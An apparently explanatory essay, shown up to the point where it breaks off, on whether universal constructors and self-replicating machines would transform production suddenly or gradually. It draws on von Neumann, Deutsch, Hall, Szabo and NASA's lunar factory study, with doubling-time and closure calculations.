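# Universal constructors: would self-replicating production arrive suddenly or spread gradually?

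## What is a universal constructor, and what would count as a singularity?

A universal constructor is a hypothetical programmable machine that could carry out every transformation the laws of physics permit, including building another universal constructor. It would be the physical counterpart of a universal computer, which can run any computation. In *A Kibitzer in the Game of Constructors*, the physicist Vlatko Vedral likens constructors to 3D printers that could make a burger, a house or a car at the press of a button. Nobody has yet built such a machine or proved that physics allows one.

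The idea of a universal constructor comes from John von Neumann and David Deutsch. In the late 1940s, von Neumann, a mathematician, worked out the logic by which a machine could build a copy of itself. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), Deutsch, a physicist, included the universal constructor in a proposed theory of physics about which transformations are possible and which are not.

Machines that can build copies of themselves could multiply, and if they could also build anything else, they would multiply the supply of nearly everything people buy. Some people expect the first universal constructors to end the economy as we know it within a few years. Others expect early models to be slow, wasteful and dependent on human help, and to spread much as earlier technologies did. The disagreement is mostly about speed, and it is hard to follow because people use "self-replicating machine", "universal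 constructor" and "singularity" for several different things.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann began with two statements that each seem obvious but contradict one another. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over evolutionary time their descendants have become more complicated still. Machines, however, appear to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than anything it cuts, and an automaton that builds another must contain a full description of its product as well as rules for assembling it. Complexity should therefore decrease with each generation of machines.

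Von Neumann gave his answer in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He argued that both statements hold, on opposite sides of a threshold. Automata with too few parts can make only simpler automata. Above some critical size, which he guessed at millions of parts, an automaton can make others as complex as itself or more so, and the process "can become explosive". He was describing growth in complexity from one generation to the next, not runaway industrial growth, and he gave no rate for it.

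To show that a machine could cross the threshold, von Neumann imagined an automaton floating in a container with a practically unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of parts. In lectures the year before, he had described eight: four that carry and combine signals, a rigid girder, an organ that welds, another that cuts, and a "muscle" that contracts to nothing when it receives a signal. He left fuel and energy for a later attempt. He warned that the value of the result depends on the choice of parts. Starting with parts as capable as whole organisms would assume what needs to be explained, while starting with atoms would entangle the problem in chemistry. The same difficulty applies to every later claim about a machine that copies itself, since a robot that assembles finished motors and chips leaves most of the manufacturing to others. The usual measure is *closure*, the share of its own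 parts, materials, energy and control that a replicating system supplies for itself. Von Neumann's automaton supplied only the control and the assembly.

The design has three working units and a description. Write φ(X) for a coded description of some machine X, which von Neumann imagined as a chain of rigid parts that works like a punched tape. Unit A, the constructor, builds any machine whose description it receives. Unit B, the copier, duplicates any description without acting on it. Unit C, the controller, switches the other two on in turn:

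1. C starts B, which turns φ(X) into two copies of φ(X).
2. C starts A, which builds X from loose parts and uses up one copy as it goes.
3. C fastens the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

The product is X together with φ(X). So far this is only manufacturing. But X may be any machine, so let it be A + B + C. Then

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C),

and the machine has reproduced itself. Von Neumann denied that this was circular: he had specified A, B and C so that they work for any X, before he chose a particular one.

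Burks added that the population can double only if B makes three copies of the description. If B makes two, A consumes one and the offspring takes the other, so the parent cannot reproduce again and the number of fertile machines stays at one. If B makes three, the parent keeps one, so each cycle starts with one complete machine and ends with two.

The automaton works from a description because a description is a linear chain, which is easier to copy than a machine. A machine's parts connect in every direction, and an automaton that tried to copy one by inspection would struggle to keep track of the pieces it had already recorded. To avoid an infinite regress, the description covers only A, B and C, not itself, and the copier gives the offspring its own copy. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, identify the key to the design as using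 the same description twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as data to copy.

Von Neumann then added a fourth unit, D, which can be any machine. Given φ(A + B + C + D), the original machine builds a copy of itself with a D attached. D might be a loom or a solar panel, so the scheme covers a factory that makes both goods and more factories. It also covers heredity, because a random change in the part of the description that specifies D produces offspring that have an altered D and pass the change on. A change to the part that specifies A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann used this kind of inheritance to distinguish true self-reproduction from the growth of crystals, which also make more of themselves.

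Molecular biologists later found much the same arrangement in cells. Freitas and Merkle match ribosomes to the constructor, DNA polymerase enzymes to the copier, regulatory molecules to the controller, and DNA to the description. Von Neumann had shown that a machine can reproduce by carrying a description that it copies separately. In *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014), the physicist Chiara Marletto argued that anything complex that reproduces accurately must carry such a description if the laws of physics do not already contain the designs of organisms.

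Von Neumann left the floating machine as a sketch. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, he moved to an imaginary grid of square cells, each with 29 possible states, where he could prove things rigorously. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts that he designed a constructor on this grid that could create any pattern of passive cells. Umberto Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first working version, which he and R. Nobili completed in 1994 under slightly extended rules. In this work, "universal" means able to build any passive pattern on a grid, which does not imply that a physical machine could make steel or microchips.

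### Deutsch's universal constructor

Deutsch set out to define universality for physics itself. His basic notion is the *task*, a set of pairs, each pairing an input state of some physical system with an output state that counts as success. For example, turning a specified mixture of ore, coal and air into steel and waste gases is a task. A *constructor* is anything that can cause such a transformation and remain able to cause it again. A catalyst fits this definition, and a car factory fits it approximately.

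The requirement that a constructor remain able to repeat its task is stricter than it looks. If a machine's battery dies on its last run, the machine can't do the task again, so it wasn't a constructor before that run either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier run, back to the first. Deutsch solves this by counting the charged battery as an input. The statement of the task must include energy, raw materials and waste. Listing these is useful in economic arguments too, because the definition of a constructor doesn't imply that its supplies are free.

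In Deutsch's sense, a task is *possible* if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well the performer could retain the ability to do it again. If no law rules out a cure for some disease, the cure is possible even if nobody knows how to make it or can afford to. Much of the dispute over speed concerns the difference between this sense of "possible" and the everyday one.

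Inside a cell, ribosomes and their helper molecules join amino acids into proteins, and a strand of RNA specifies which protein. Deutsch observes that this machinery without the RNA is a *programmable constructor*. Its *repertoire* is the set of tasks that some program would enable it to perform. A *universal constructor* is a programmable constructor whose repertoire is the union of the repertoires of all possible programmable constructors. It could do any job that any programmable machine could do, though it might first need one-off programming and have to build some intermediate machines.

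Deutsch argues that such a machine can plausibly exist. If human engineers could build something from instructions, someone could presumably translate those instructions into a program for a robot R with humanlike hands. Since R could also build any other such robot, it could perform every task that humans can achieve. If R were still not universal, some possible task would be beyond human reach, presumably because it needs knowledge that only another kind of being could create. But by the same reasoning, those beings could have a robot of their own, R′. Connecting R and R′ to a device that passes each job to the right one would produce a machine that could do everything either robot can. It seems implausible that a law of nature would forbid the two sides from cooperating in this way.

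Deutsch offers this as a plausibility argument. It shows how to merge two repertoires, but not that a finite number of mergers would cover every possible task. He conjectures that the existence of a universal constructor follows from the principles of constructor theory. Walker (2017), in *Origins of Life*, called it an open problem whether true universal constructors can exist even in principle. In June 2026, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral still wrote conditionally in *Tests of constructor theory*, "Assuming that a universal constructor is allowed in our universe". They expect that a proof exists, and they list a paper by Deutsch, "The Universal Constructor", as in preparation. Given only a program by its user, their machine must find its own power and raw materials and keep itself in repair, which is more than von Neumann required.

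*Quantum mechanical Universal constructor* proves that no deterministic universal quantum constructor can operate with finite resources. The proof concerns a machine that could replicate an arbitrary quantum system. It does not seem to refute Deutsch's definition, because his universal constructor has to perform only possible tasks, and quantum theory already rules out the exact copying of arbitrary states.

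Walker and Deutsch also differ on how close anything now comes to universality. Walker thinks technological civilisation comes closer than the living cell, citing examples such as satellites and the production of technetium, an element she notes does not occur naturally on Earth. Deutsch guesses that neither a person nor civilisation approximates a universal constructor, because people may refuse to follow arbitrary instructions. These views are compatible, since civilisation can make an enormous range of things but nobody can program it. If Walker is right about that range, industry and its workers can already do much of what an early universal constructor would do, and the economic novelty would be doing it without the workers and copying the whole system at will.

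Deutsch's definition includes no minimum speed. A machine that took a century to make its first simple object would still qualify, provided it could eventually make everything else. So a proof that universal constructors can exist wouldn't show how quickly the first ones would work.

### Copying, universality and molecular assemblers

A *self-replicating machine* is a machine or factory that can build a working copy of itself. Marletto's *Constructor Theory of Life* defines it more exactly as a constructor for another instance of itself, given raw materials that contain neither the machine nor constructors for it. This excludes a machine that needs a ready-made factory for its own kind among its supplies. Bacteria qualify, and Marletto and colleagues count them among the accurate self-reproducers, each with a programmable constructor inside. But a machine that can copy itself can't necessarily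 make everything. Nobody supposes that a single bacterium could make jet engines if given the right DNA.

Self-replication is a much smaller achievement than universal construction. Barry McMullin, a researcher whom Freitas and Merkle quote, calls universality "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to replicate. McMullin also notes that a constructor that can build every machine in some set need not belong to that set, so it may not be able to build itself. But Deutsch's definition covers all possible tasks, so a universal constructor in his sense could build another if building one is possible.

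*Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), a history of the idea, distinguishes three kinds of machine: those that only copy themselves, those that can also evolve, and "maker-replicators", which manufacture other goods to order. The economic argument is about maker-replicators, which need not be universal. A cluster of machines that could produce robots and solar panels but no medicines would fall well short of Deutsch's definition, but could still transform an economy if it multiplied fast enough. A rapid transition might therefore begin before any universal constructor exists. A universal constructor that took years to copy itself, on the other hand, might change little for a long time.

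A *molecular assembler* is a device that would position atoms and molecules for precisely defined chemical reactions, as K. Eric Drexler imagined in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The term refers to a method of building, while "self-replicating" and "universal" describe what a machine can achieve. Drexler did not claim that assemblers would be universal, and wrote that they "will not be able to build everything that could exist" (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). Marletto and colleagues hold that a universal constructor must be macroscopic, which a single assembler would not be. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an exchange between Drexler and Richard Smalley of Rice University over whether assemblers are physically possible. Doubts about assemblers don't rule out factories that replicate with ordinary machine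 tools.

### Singularity, doubling time and a test for suddenness

A technological *singularity* is a point at which change becomes so fast that earlier trends and expectations fail. The most familiar version is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at a rising pace. Replicating machines could also lead to a singularity by speeding up physical production. Taylor and Dorin describe a population that grows from one machine to two, then four, eight and sixteen, and conclude that "Everything we know about economics would be turned on its head." Deutsch expects that once universal constructors exist, wealth will consist almost entirely of knowledge.

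Repeated doubling does not by itself imply speed, since a population can double every week or every century. What matters is the *doubling time*, the time T that a stock of machines takes to double. With N₀ machines at the start and a constant T, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

Suppose replicating machines supply a thousandth of all output, their output grows in proportion to their number, and the rest of the economy doesn't grow. They will reach half of all output after about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. That takes ten months if the doubling time T is one month, ten years if T is one year, and thirty years if T is three years.

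Output also depends on whether people want it and can use it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through an economy as users adopt it and adapt to it, and it can be slower than replication. Replicating factories might be able to double every year, but if permits, retraining and the redesign of other businesses took ten years, much of the new capacity would stand idle or never be built.

Any forecast therefore needs a test based on results. The arrival of replicating production counts as *sudden* if its output goes from negligible to dominant faster than institutions can respond, say within a few years. It counts as *gradual* if the same change takes decades. On the simple assumptions above, a three-year transition needs a doubling time of less than four months, and a thirty-year transition needs one of three years. These cut-offs are rough, and a transition of ten or fifteen years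 would fall between them. A singularity in production would have to be sudden in this sense, but not every sudden change would be a singularity, because people might have foreseen the course it took.

We time the change from when replicated output first becomes noticeable, and a different starting point could change whether it counts as sudden. Engineers might spend forty years on *bootstrapping*, the use of existing people and machines to build, supply and improve the first replicating machines. The change could still be sudden once those machines began to multiply. But a spectacular first demonstration would not make the change sudden if output then grew slowly for a generation.

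## Why would the first universal constructors be slow?

The case for a gradual transition depends on what the first working machine would be like. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The first universal constructor will be inefficient. It will work slowly and waste energy and materials.
2. People will have to build it, supply it and repair it.
3. Existing specialised industry will outcompete it for most goods.
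4. Each improvement to it will take new knowledge, which takes time to create.
5. So universal constructors will improve and spread step by step, with no abrupt takeoff.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its four premises come from writers who were answering different questions, and none of them combines all four. Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, suspected that general-purpose machines have to be slow. A blog post from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, argued that specialised machinery would outperform universal constructors at making goods. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, started with a machine built by hand and found that design work would determine the pace after that. Deutsch holds that almost every transformation depends on knowledge, but his 2012 paper leaves open how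 quickly universal constructors would multiply.

### Universality and speed

A universal constructor can be slow because a task, as Deutsch defines it, does not specify what happens between its input and its output, or how long the constructor takes (Deutsch and Marletto 2025, *Constructor theory of time*). Deutsch and Marletto leave time out because they want the fundamental laws of physics to consist only of statements about which tasks are possible, and they treat time as something that emerges from the behaviour of clocks. A constructor has no deadline, but it must give some measurable sign that it has finished. Otherwise a computer that flashed "yes" and "no" in turn would count as having answered any question.

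The word "possible" sets a standard only for accuracy and reliability, not for speed, and greater accuracy may well take longer.

A universal constructor would have to build things faster than its half-finished products decayed. Deutsch notes that the random jostling of molecules would, extremely rarely, assemble a car from its components, but the components would rust long before that. A factory produces cars because it works much faster than these competing processes. This requirement rules out some absurdly slow constructors but still allows very slow ones.

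Waste is different, because the definition of a task includes the energy and materials it uses. Making a tonne of steel with half as much energy is a separate task. If that task is possible, a universal constructor must be able to do it, given the right program. So the first premise can only mean that a universal constructor would be wasteful until it has built itself better tools.

### A cost paid once

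Deutsch explains how it would get those tools by comparing constructors with computers. A universal computer can imitate any other computer, but the imitation may take many more steps than the original on every run. A programmable constructor can instead mimic a machine C by building a C and passing all later inputs to it. The new C then does the work, using much the same resources as any other C would.

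Deutsch writes the overhead of programming a constructor P to perform a task A as c(P, A). It is a constant. It depends on the machine and the task, but not on how many times P then performs the task or on which inputs it receives. If the specialised machine spends k on each item, then N items cost

c(P, A) + N × k,

and the average cost of an item is k + c(P, A)/N, which gets closer to k as N grows.

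Suppose a general-purpose machine takes 100 hours to make a bicycle with its own arms. It could instead spend 9,900 hours building a factory that makes one bicycle an hour. If only one bicycle is needed, making it directly is much faster. For 100 bicycles, both methods take 10,000 hours. For 10,000 bicycles, the factory method takes 19,900 hours and the direct method takes a million.

The factory may need parts that P cannot make directly, so P may have to build tools that build the factory. Deutsch sorts tasks by how many levels of construction they require. A constructor's *n*th-level repertoire is the set of tasks it can perform using no more than *n* levels. A universal constructor might carve a spoon itself, build a loom to weave cloth, and build machine tools that build a chip-making machine. Deutsch presumes that every universal constructor reaches universality at some finite level,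 and he conjectures that a single upper bound on that level holds for all of them. Such a bound would limit how many levels a universal constructor needs, but not how long each level takes.

Nothing limits the size of the overhead c(P, A), which gives gradualists some support. The first universal constructor might need decades to build its first chip factory, while existing chipmakers already have theirs. But once the factory is built, the constructor's own inefficiency no longer matters, so a slow constructor can still lead to efficient production. If it began by building a faster constructor, every later overhead would shrink too. The overhead also seems to exclude research. The user supplies the program, so c(P, A) covers the work of carrying out an existing design.

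Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, turned Deutsch's point into a theorem about computers. Let T(i, x) be the cost, in time or some other resource, of running computer i on input x. Dewey calls a universal computer u *additively efficient* if, for every other computer i, there is a program p and a constant c such that u, given p and x, produces the same result as i, and

T(u, px) ≤ T(i, x) + c for every input x.

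So u may be slower than i by a fixed amount, but never by a multiple that grows with the job.

Dewey proved that such a computer exists if two conditions hold. First, costs must be *subadditive*, meaning a whole process costs no more than the sum of its stages. Second, some computer u must be able to construct any other computer and hand it the input, at a cost that doesn't depend on the input. If u builds computer i at a cost of at most c, and i then runs on input x at a cost of T(i, x), subadditivity implies that the whole process costs at most c + T(i, x).

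Either condition could fail in an economy. Dewey notes that subadditivity breaks down for a resource that gets more expensive as a process takes more of it. Copper, land and grid connections can all do this. A constructor that bid up the price of copper while building its factory would then pay more to run the factory. Dewey argues that a machine that can construct any other is plausible, but doesn't prove it. People already use machines to build most machines, so one system could in principle combine every manufacturing ability humanity now has. Dewey adds that no present-day computer is flexible enough to be additively efficient, and expects the idea to become relevant only in the long run. The theorem puts no limit on c, so it leaves open how long the expensive first stage would last.

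### Hall's model of replication

If a slow machine can copy itself, its numbers may make up for its slowness. J. Storrs Hall, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, gave a simple model of how fast the copies would accumulate. Each machine has n operating units, and each unit performs a basic assembly operations per second. It takes s operations to build a copy of the machine. The time for one generation is then

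g = s/(a × n).

The generation time g is also the doubling time, so one machine becomes 2^(t/g) machines after time t. For example, if s is 10¹² operations, a is 10⁶ operations per second and n is 1, a generation takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Ten generations, or about 116 days, would produce about a thousand machines.

The population formula assumes that each new machine starts building at once. Freitas and Merkle call such machines "birth-mature replicators" and contrast them with Fibonacci's rabbits, which wait one period before they breed. With that delay, the population eventually grows by about 62% per generation instead of 100%, and doubling takes about 1.44 generations.

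Adding more arms does not necessarily speed up replication. If a second arm doubles n but makes the machine twice as complicated, s also doubles and g stays at 11.6 days, because the machine builds twice as fast but has twice as much to build. A specialised unit that does only one job can be both simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm, so it raises the working rate proportionally more than it raises s, provided the rest of the system keeps it busy. If a set of specialised units adds 20% to s in the example and quadruples the total rate of work, the generation time falls to about three and a half days.

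Hall then compared two imaginary molecular systems, one very simple and one very complex. The simple one is a robot arm that follows broadcast instructions and places atoms one at a time. The complex one has about 100 "molecular mills" (assembly lines that each make one type of part), along with conveyors and manipulators that put the parts together.

| | Simple arm | System of mills |
|---|---|---|
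| Size in atoms | 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Atoms placed per second | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| Time to copy itself | about 28 hours | 2 milliseconds |
| Generations until the population places 10²⁰ atoms per second | 60 | 17 |
| Total time from one machine | about 69 days | 34 milliseconds |

The system of mills is 200,000 times as large as the arm, but it works ten trillion times as fast, so it copies itself in a fifty-millionth of the time. Hall's target of 10²⁰ atoms per second is modest by industrial standards. If the atoms are carbon, it comes to about 170 grams a day.

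Nobody has built either system, and these figures are not forecasts. Hall chose the designs to mark the ends of a range. His claim that a mill could be ten times simpler than an arm rests on what he called an "offhand, intuitive comparison" with industrial equipment. The calculation also assumes that energy, materials and instructions arrive as fast as the machines can use them. Szabo reports that the engineer Tim May objected to estimates of this type on the grounds that designing a machine that works correctly through the trillions of physical states on the way to a finished copy is much harder than counting molecules and operations.

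Taken at face value, Hall's numbers weaken the gradualist's case more than they support it. His slow machine doubles in 28 hours, whereas on the simple assumptions in the previous section, even a three-year transition implies a doubling time of about four months. The first premise therefore has to specify how slow the machines would be. A thirty-year transition implies a doubling time of about three years. To be that slow at a million operations per second, a machine would have to need about 10¹⁴ operations to copy itself, a thousand times as many as Hall's arm.

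A large machine could easily take years to copy itself. Suppose a factory robot performs one operation per second and needs 100 million operations to make another robot, including its motors and chips. It would take just over three years to make the copy. Marletto and colleagues hold that a universal constructor must be macroscopic, which makes slow early models more plausible. But a macroscopic constructor could still be fast, because a large factory can contain many small, fast units.

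### General machines against specialised ones

The Foresight post cites Drexler for the claim that specialised, mill-style machinery is considerably more efficient than universal constructors at making things, and estimates the difference as months against milliseconds. "Nobody is going to want universal constructors except for research," it concludes. The post was a reply to people who thought that only a world government could manage self-replicating machines, and it does not forecast economic growth.

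The post's estimate is probably not independent of Hall's, since its months and milliseconds match his totals of 69 days and 34 milliseconds. In Hall's model, those totals are how long one machine takes to multiply until its descendants have a macroscopic output, not how long a product takes to make. The post also counts elephants and yeast as universal constructors, though neither is universal in Deutsch's sense.

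A bigger problem is that both sides of the comparison are hypothetical. The gradualist premise is about existing industry, which has no molecular mills. If mills did outcompete universal constructors, the result would hardly be gradual, because the mills in Hall's model copy themselves in 2 milliseconds. His proposed architecture doesn't need a general-purpose machine at its centre either. In its mature form, assembly lines build robots and the robots build assembly lines, so the two replicate together although neither can copy itself alone. The gradualist therefore has to show both that universal constructors would lose to specialised machines and that the specialised machines would not multiply quickly themselves.

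Szabo wrote that "generality vs. speed is probably a fundamental tradeoff." He expected very fast robots that could make a certain class of products but couldn't replicate, while systems that supplied more of their own needs would replicate slowly. His evidence was mostly biological. A bacterium depends on the food web around it, while the lichen, which he thought might be the simplest self-sufficient replicator, takes correspondingly longer to reproduce. He saw the same pattern in 3D printers and computer-driven workshops, which make an industrial economy more self-contained but sacrifice some speed or efficiency.

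The "probably" is needed because a handful of analogies can't establish a law. The trade-off might also fail in a group of machines like Hall's loop, where each machine can be specialized and fast while the group as a whole makes everything it needs. But such a group has to move parts and materials between many different machines, and Hall identified logistics as the major new concern.

Today's manufacturers have a more immediate advantage over a universal constructor because they have already paid for their factories, while it would first have to incur c(P, A) for each kind of product. This should protect them in markets for goods that sell in large numbers, such as cars and chips. It would protect them much less where nobody has found it worthwhile to build a dedicated factory, as with prototypes, custom equipment and spare parts for old machines. In the bicycle example, the general-purpose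 machine does better without a factory for any order below 100.

Those small markets might grow. Szabo pointed out that the trillionth widget will not bring in much revenue, so flexibility should become more valuable as industry gets faster. He thought manufacturers with robot time to spare would give up orders of magnitude in efficiency to gain flexibility. Slowness may also not be much of a commercial handicap if the machines copy themselves cheaply, because a thousand slow machines can produce as much as one that is a thousand times faster. Wasting energy and materials would be a more lasting disadvantage, because every copy would waste them too.

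### Help from people

People would, almost by definition, have to build the first universal constructor, since no earlier one could do it for them. Deutsch names the *pharaonic* version of a task after the pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks. It includes building the constructor and obtaining the resources to build it. That takes other constructors, which something must have built in turn, and so on back to things that occur naturally. Marletto and colleagues expect it can be proved that non-universal constructors could build a universal one. Hall's scheme also starts with a small framework, one assembly robot and a pile of parts supplied from outside.

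It is less clear whether the machine would keep needing help from people. Hall counts a system as self-replicating even if its raw materials, energy and control come from outside, so his machines could depend on people indefinitely. Deutsch observes that factories gradually deteriorate without maintenance, which is some reason to expect that people would have to repair the machines. But by Marletto and colleagues' definition, a machine that people have to supply and repair is not yet a universal constructor.

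The gradualist premise is therefore better understood as a claim about the machines that precede universal constructors, which could make a wide range of things with human help. If these machines needed a little less help each year, most of the economic change might happen before anyone completed a universal constructor. But the need for human help might instead limit growth until the end, in which case removing the last few workers could sharply shorten the doubling time.

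### Knowledge and design time

Deutsch gives the most general reason to expect delays. He argues that almost every possible transformation could happen through someone creating the knowledge to cause it and then applying that knowledge. In Naval's 2024 interview podcast *The Deutsch Files II*, Deutsch said that evolution and human thought are so far the only things we know of that can create knowledge.

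He makes the same point in economic terms by defining wealth as the set of transformations a person or society could perform without creating new knowledge. Until now, the limited capacity of fixed installations such as mines and power stations has also restricted wealth. Universal constructors would largely remove that restriction, so the growth of wealth would depend on how quickly people worked out what to make and how.

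Yet a population of machines can grow without improving. In Hall's model, the number of machines of a fixed design doubles every g without any new discoveries. The need for new knowledge would slow the arrival of better machines, but it would not stop the existing ones from multiplying. The gradualist argument therefore works only if the early design has a long doubling time and later designs also come slowly.

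Hall's calculations show how quickly a poor design could lead to a good one if both designs were ready. A single simple arm would take more than 600 years to build the system of mills atom by atom. It would do much better to copy itself first. Write s for the size of one arm and S for the size of the job. After k generations there are 2^k arms to share the work, so the total time is

g × (k + S/(s × 2^k)).

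Each extra generation of copying adds to the first term and halves the second. The total time is shortest when s × 2^k = S × ln 2, which is when the arms together amount to about 69% of the job. Here that takes 17 generations. After 472 hours there are 131,072 arms, and they build the system of mills in another 42 hours, so the whole job takes about three weeks.

Intermediate designs would shorten it further. Hall imagined a series in which each machine is 5.8 times as complex as the one before but copies itself in half the time. Each design runs for two generations, and its population then builds the first machine of the next design. The first step takes about 100 hours, the second 50, the third 25, and so on. The total never exceeds about 200 hours, however many designs there are, so Hall suggested the name "Zeno's Factory". By about the 25th design, the machines would copy themselves roughly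 as fast as the system of mills. Not far beyond that, nobody could deliver materials, energy and instructions fast enough.

Hall thought engineers would run out of designs well before they reached those physical limits. They would need the whole series almost at once, so in practice construction would take as long as the design work. Suppose each of 25 designs took a year, and engineers could start each one only when the previous machine was running. The 200 hours of construction would then be spread over about 25 years, much as a gradualist would expect. But if engineers had finished all 25 designs before building the first machine, the takeoff would last just over a week.

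So it matters a lot whether engineers can design a machine without first learning from its predecessor. Deutsch's general view of knowledge suggests they often can't. He told Naval that mistakes are everywhere, and that almost all the effort in a scientific experiment goes into working out what the errors could be and preventing or measuring them. A series of 25 untested designs would presumably contain many errors, and some might show up only in a working machine.

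Szabo was more hopeful about design on a computer. He thought genetic algorithms, which search for designs by imitating natural selection, might produce machines far more complex than a human engineer could design or fully understand, given fast and accurate simulations of molecules. He suspected that the main obstacle to a small molecular replicator would be that no such machine could work, rather than a lack of design skill. Deutsch doubts that such searches are creative. He told Naval that simulated organisms always improve for a while and then stop, and that the walking robots he once saw in a lecture would do nothing new unless a graduate student thought of it. Szabo was writing in 1994 and Deutsch was speaking in January 2024, so neither is a good guide to what automated design can do now. If AI systems can create the missing knowledge, the delay will depend on how fast they work and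 how much physical testing their designs need.

In 2012, Deutsch reasoned that if a universal constructor is possible, there must be a smallest one. He asked whether it would be just a curiosity, like the simplest Turing machine (a minimal computer that interests mainly theorists), or would "rapidly become the commonest pattern of matter in the universe", but he did not say which he expected.

In his 2012 paper, he allowed that the smallest universal constructor might be the size of molecules. If it were much larger, he wrote, general-purpose nanotechnology would always depend on macroscopic control and support systems. If he, Marletto and Vedral are now right that it must be macroscopic, a tiny arm like Hall's could only be one component of a universal constructor, and the time the arm took to copy itself would matter less than the time needed to copy everything that supported it.

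## How much human help have self-replicating machines needed?

The self-replicating machines that engineers have built so far start from manufactured parts, need people to assemble the copies, or both. Whether this keeps growth slow depends on what the machines cannot make or do themselves and how fast others can provide it.

### What complete closure would require

Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on a NASA study of a self-replicating factory, divided closure into matter, energy and information. Matter closure means the system can extract its own materials, shape them into parts and assemble the parts. Energy closure means it can generate enough usable power, and information closure means it can control the whole process. If people on Earth steered robots on the Moon, the robots could do all the physical work and still lack information closure. A fully closed system would still take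 in sunlight and rock from its surroundings, but it would collect them itself.

A list of the machine's own parts understates the job, because the factory must also make all the tools that make those parts, as *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out. A lathe needs hard cutting tips, the tips need a press and a furnace, and the furnace needs heating elements. Freitas and Zachary gave the condition for such a chain to end: making each part must, on average, add fewer than one new part to the list. Suppose a design has N kinds of parts and each kind adds r new ones. The complete list is then

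N + Nr + Nr² + … = N/(1 − r), if r is less than 1.

A design with 1,000 kinds of parts grows to 2,000 kinds if r is 0.5, and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r were 1 or more, the list of parts would never end. The list must be finite, because the industrial economy, with people in it, makes all its own machines. But Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

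A factory that can make every kind of part must also make enough of each in time, because a single slow bearing grinder could hold up every copy.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that a factory could supply 90–96% of its own matter. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", because the system needs them only in small amounts but can't work without them. Freitas and Zachary list microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These weigh very little, but they take purer materials, finer tolerances and more specialised equipment to make than anything else in the factory. The factory would need a chip plant to make even the few grams of chips that a robot may need.

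Even a small percentage of supplies from Earth can also be a large amount. The National Space Society describes a design for a space factory that would make about 100,000 tons of satellite components a year, roughly 90% of it from lunar material. People would still have to send up about 7,800 tons a year from Earth, because the Moon lacks some of the materials and some components would be too difficult to make in space.

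### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team worked out how a factory on the Moon might copy itself. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" that would land, unpack itself and build more machinery from lunar soil. Mining robots would dig the soil, chemical plants would separate it into elements, and other machines would make and assemble parts. The seed would cover a disc 120 metres across and draw 1.7 megawatts from a canopy of solar cells. After a year of setting up, it would produce its own weight in machinery every year.

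The team wanted replication because a plant that could not copy itself would be far too slow at the scale some planners had in mind. Freitas and Merkle recount an earlier estimate that a 100-ton lunar plant of this kind would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells.

The team assumed the one-year copying time, though people sometimes cite it as a finding. It chose 100 tons partly because NASA could foresee landing that much, roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions, and partly because some equipment would not work well if it were much smaller. Freitas and Zachary say the team picked a year for similar reasons, and they call the component figures "only crude estimates". The study therefore shows what a factory would need to copy itself in a year, without establishing that one could do it.

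The design aimed for complete closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information. It even included a chip plant, which Freitas and Merkle put at 7 tons. To check the materials, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process. For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of factory is

O/(E × I),

where O is the element's share of the factory, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 93%. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains. If the factory were 10% aluminium, each kilogram of it would take about 1.6 kg of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a factory that was 1% copper would need about 750 kg of soil per kilogram. When a plant extracts all its elements from the same soil, the scarcest one determines how much it has to dig.

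The team ran the calculation for three lists of ingredients:

| Ingredients of the factory | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything US industry consumed | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average human use of non-renewable, non-fuel materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's own lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough for more than 90% closure. Reaching full closure required about ten to a thousand times as much digging. NASA therefore suggested either importing the last 5–10%, which might be cheaper, or avoiding rare elements, as its own design did.

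This calculation shows that the right atoms are available, but it would be much harder to show that robots could turn them into a working chip. The team also thought a lunar factory might be inefficient or uneconomical without a few people on site to deal with unforeseen faults.

### How partial closure limits growth

A factory that makes 90% of itself might seem nearly as good as one that makes everything, and for a while it is. Let M be the number of machines, and k the rate at which they would multiply if they never ran short of anything. Each machine makes a share c of its copy, so every new machine takes 1 − c of a machine's worth of outside parts. If outside industry supplies R machines' worth of parts a year, there are enough to complete R/(1 − c) machines. The population therefore grows at

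dM/dt = min(kM, R/(1 − c)).

While there are few machines, kM is the smaller term, so the population grows exponentially. Once M reaches R/(k(1 − c)), the outside supply limits growth, and the population increases by the same number of machines each year.

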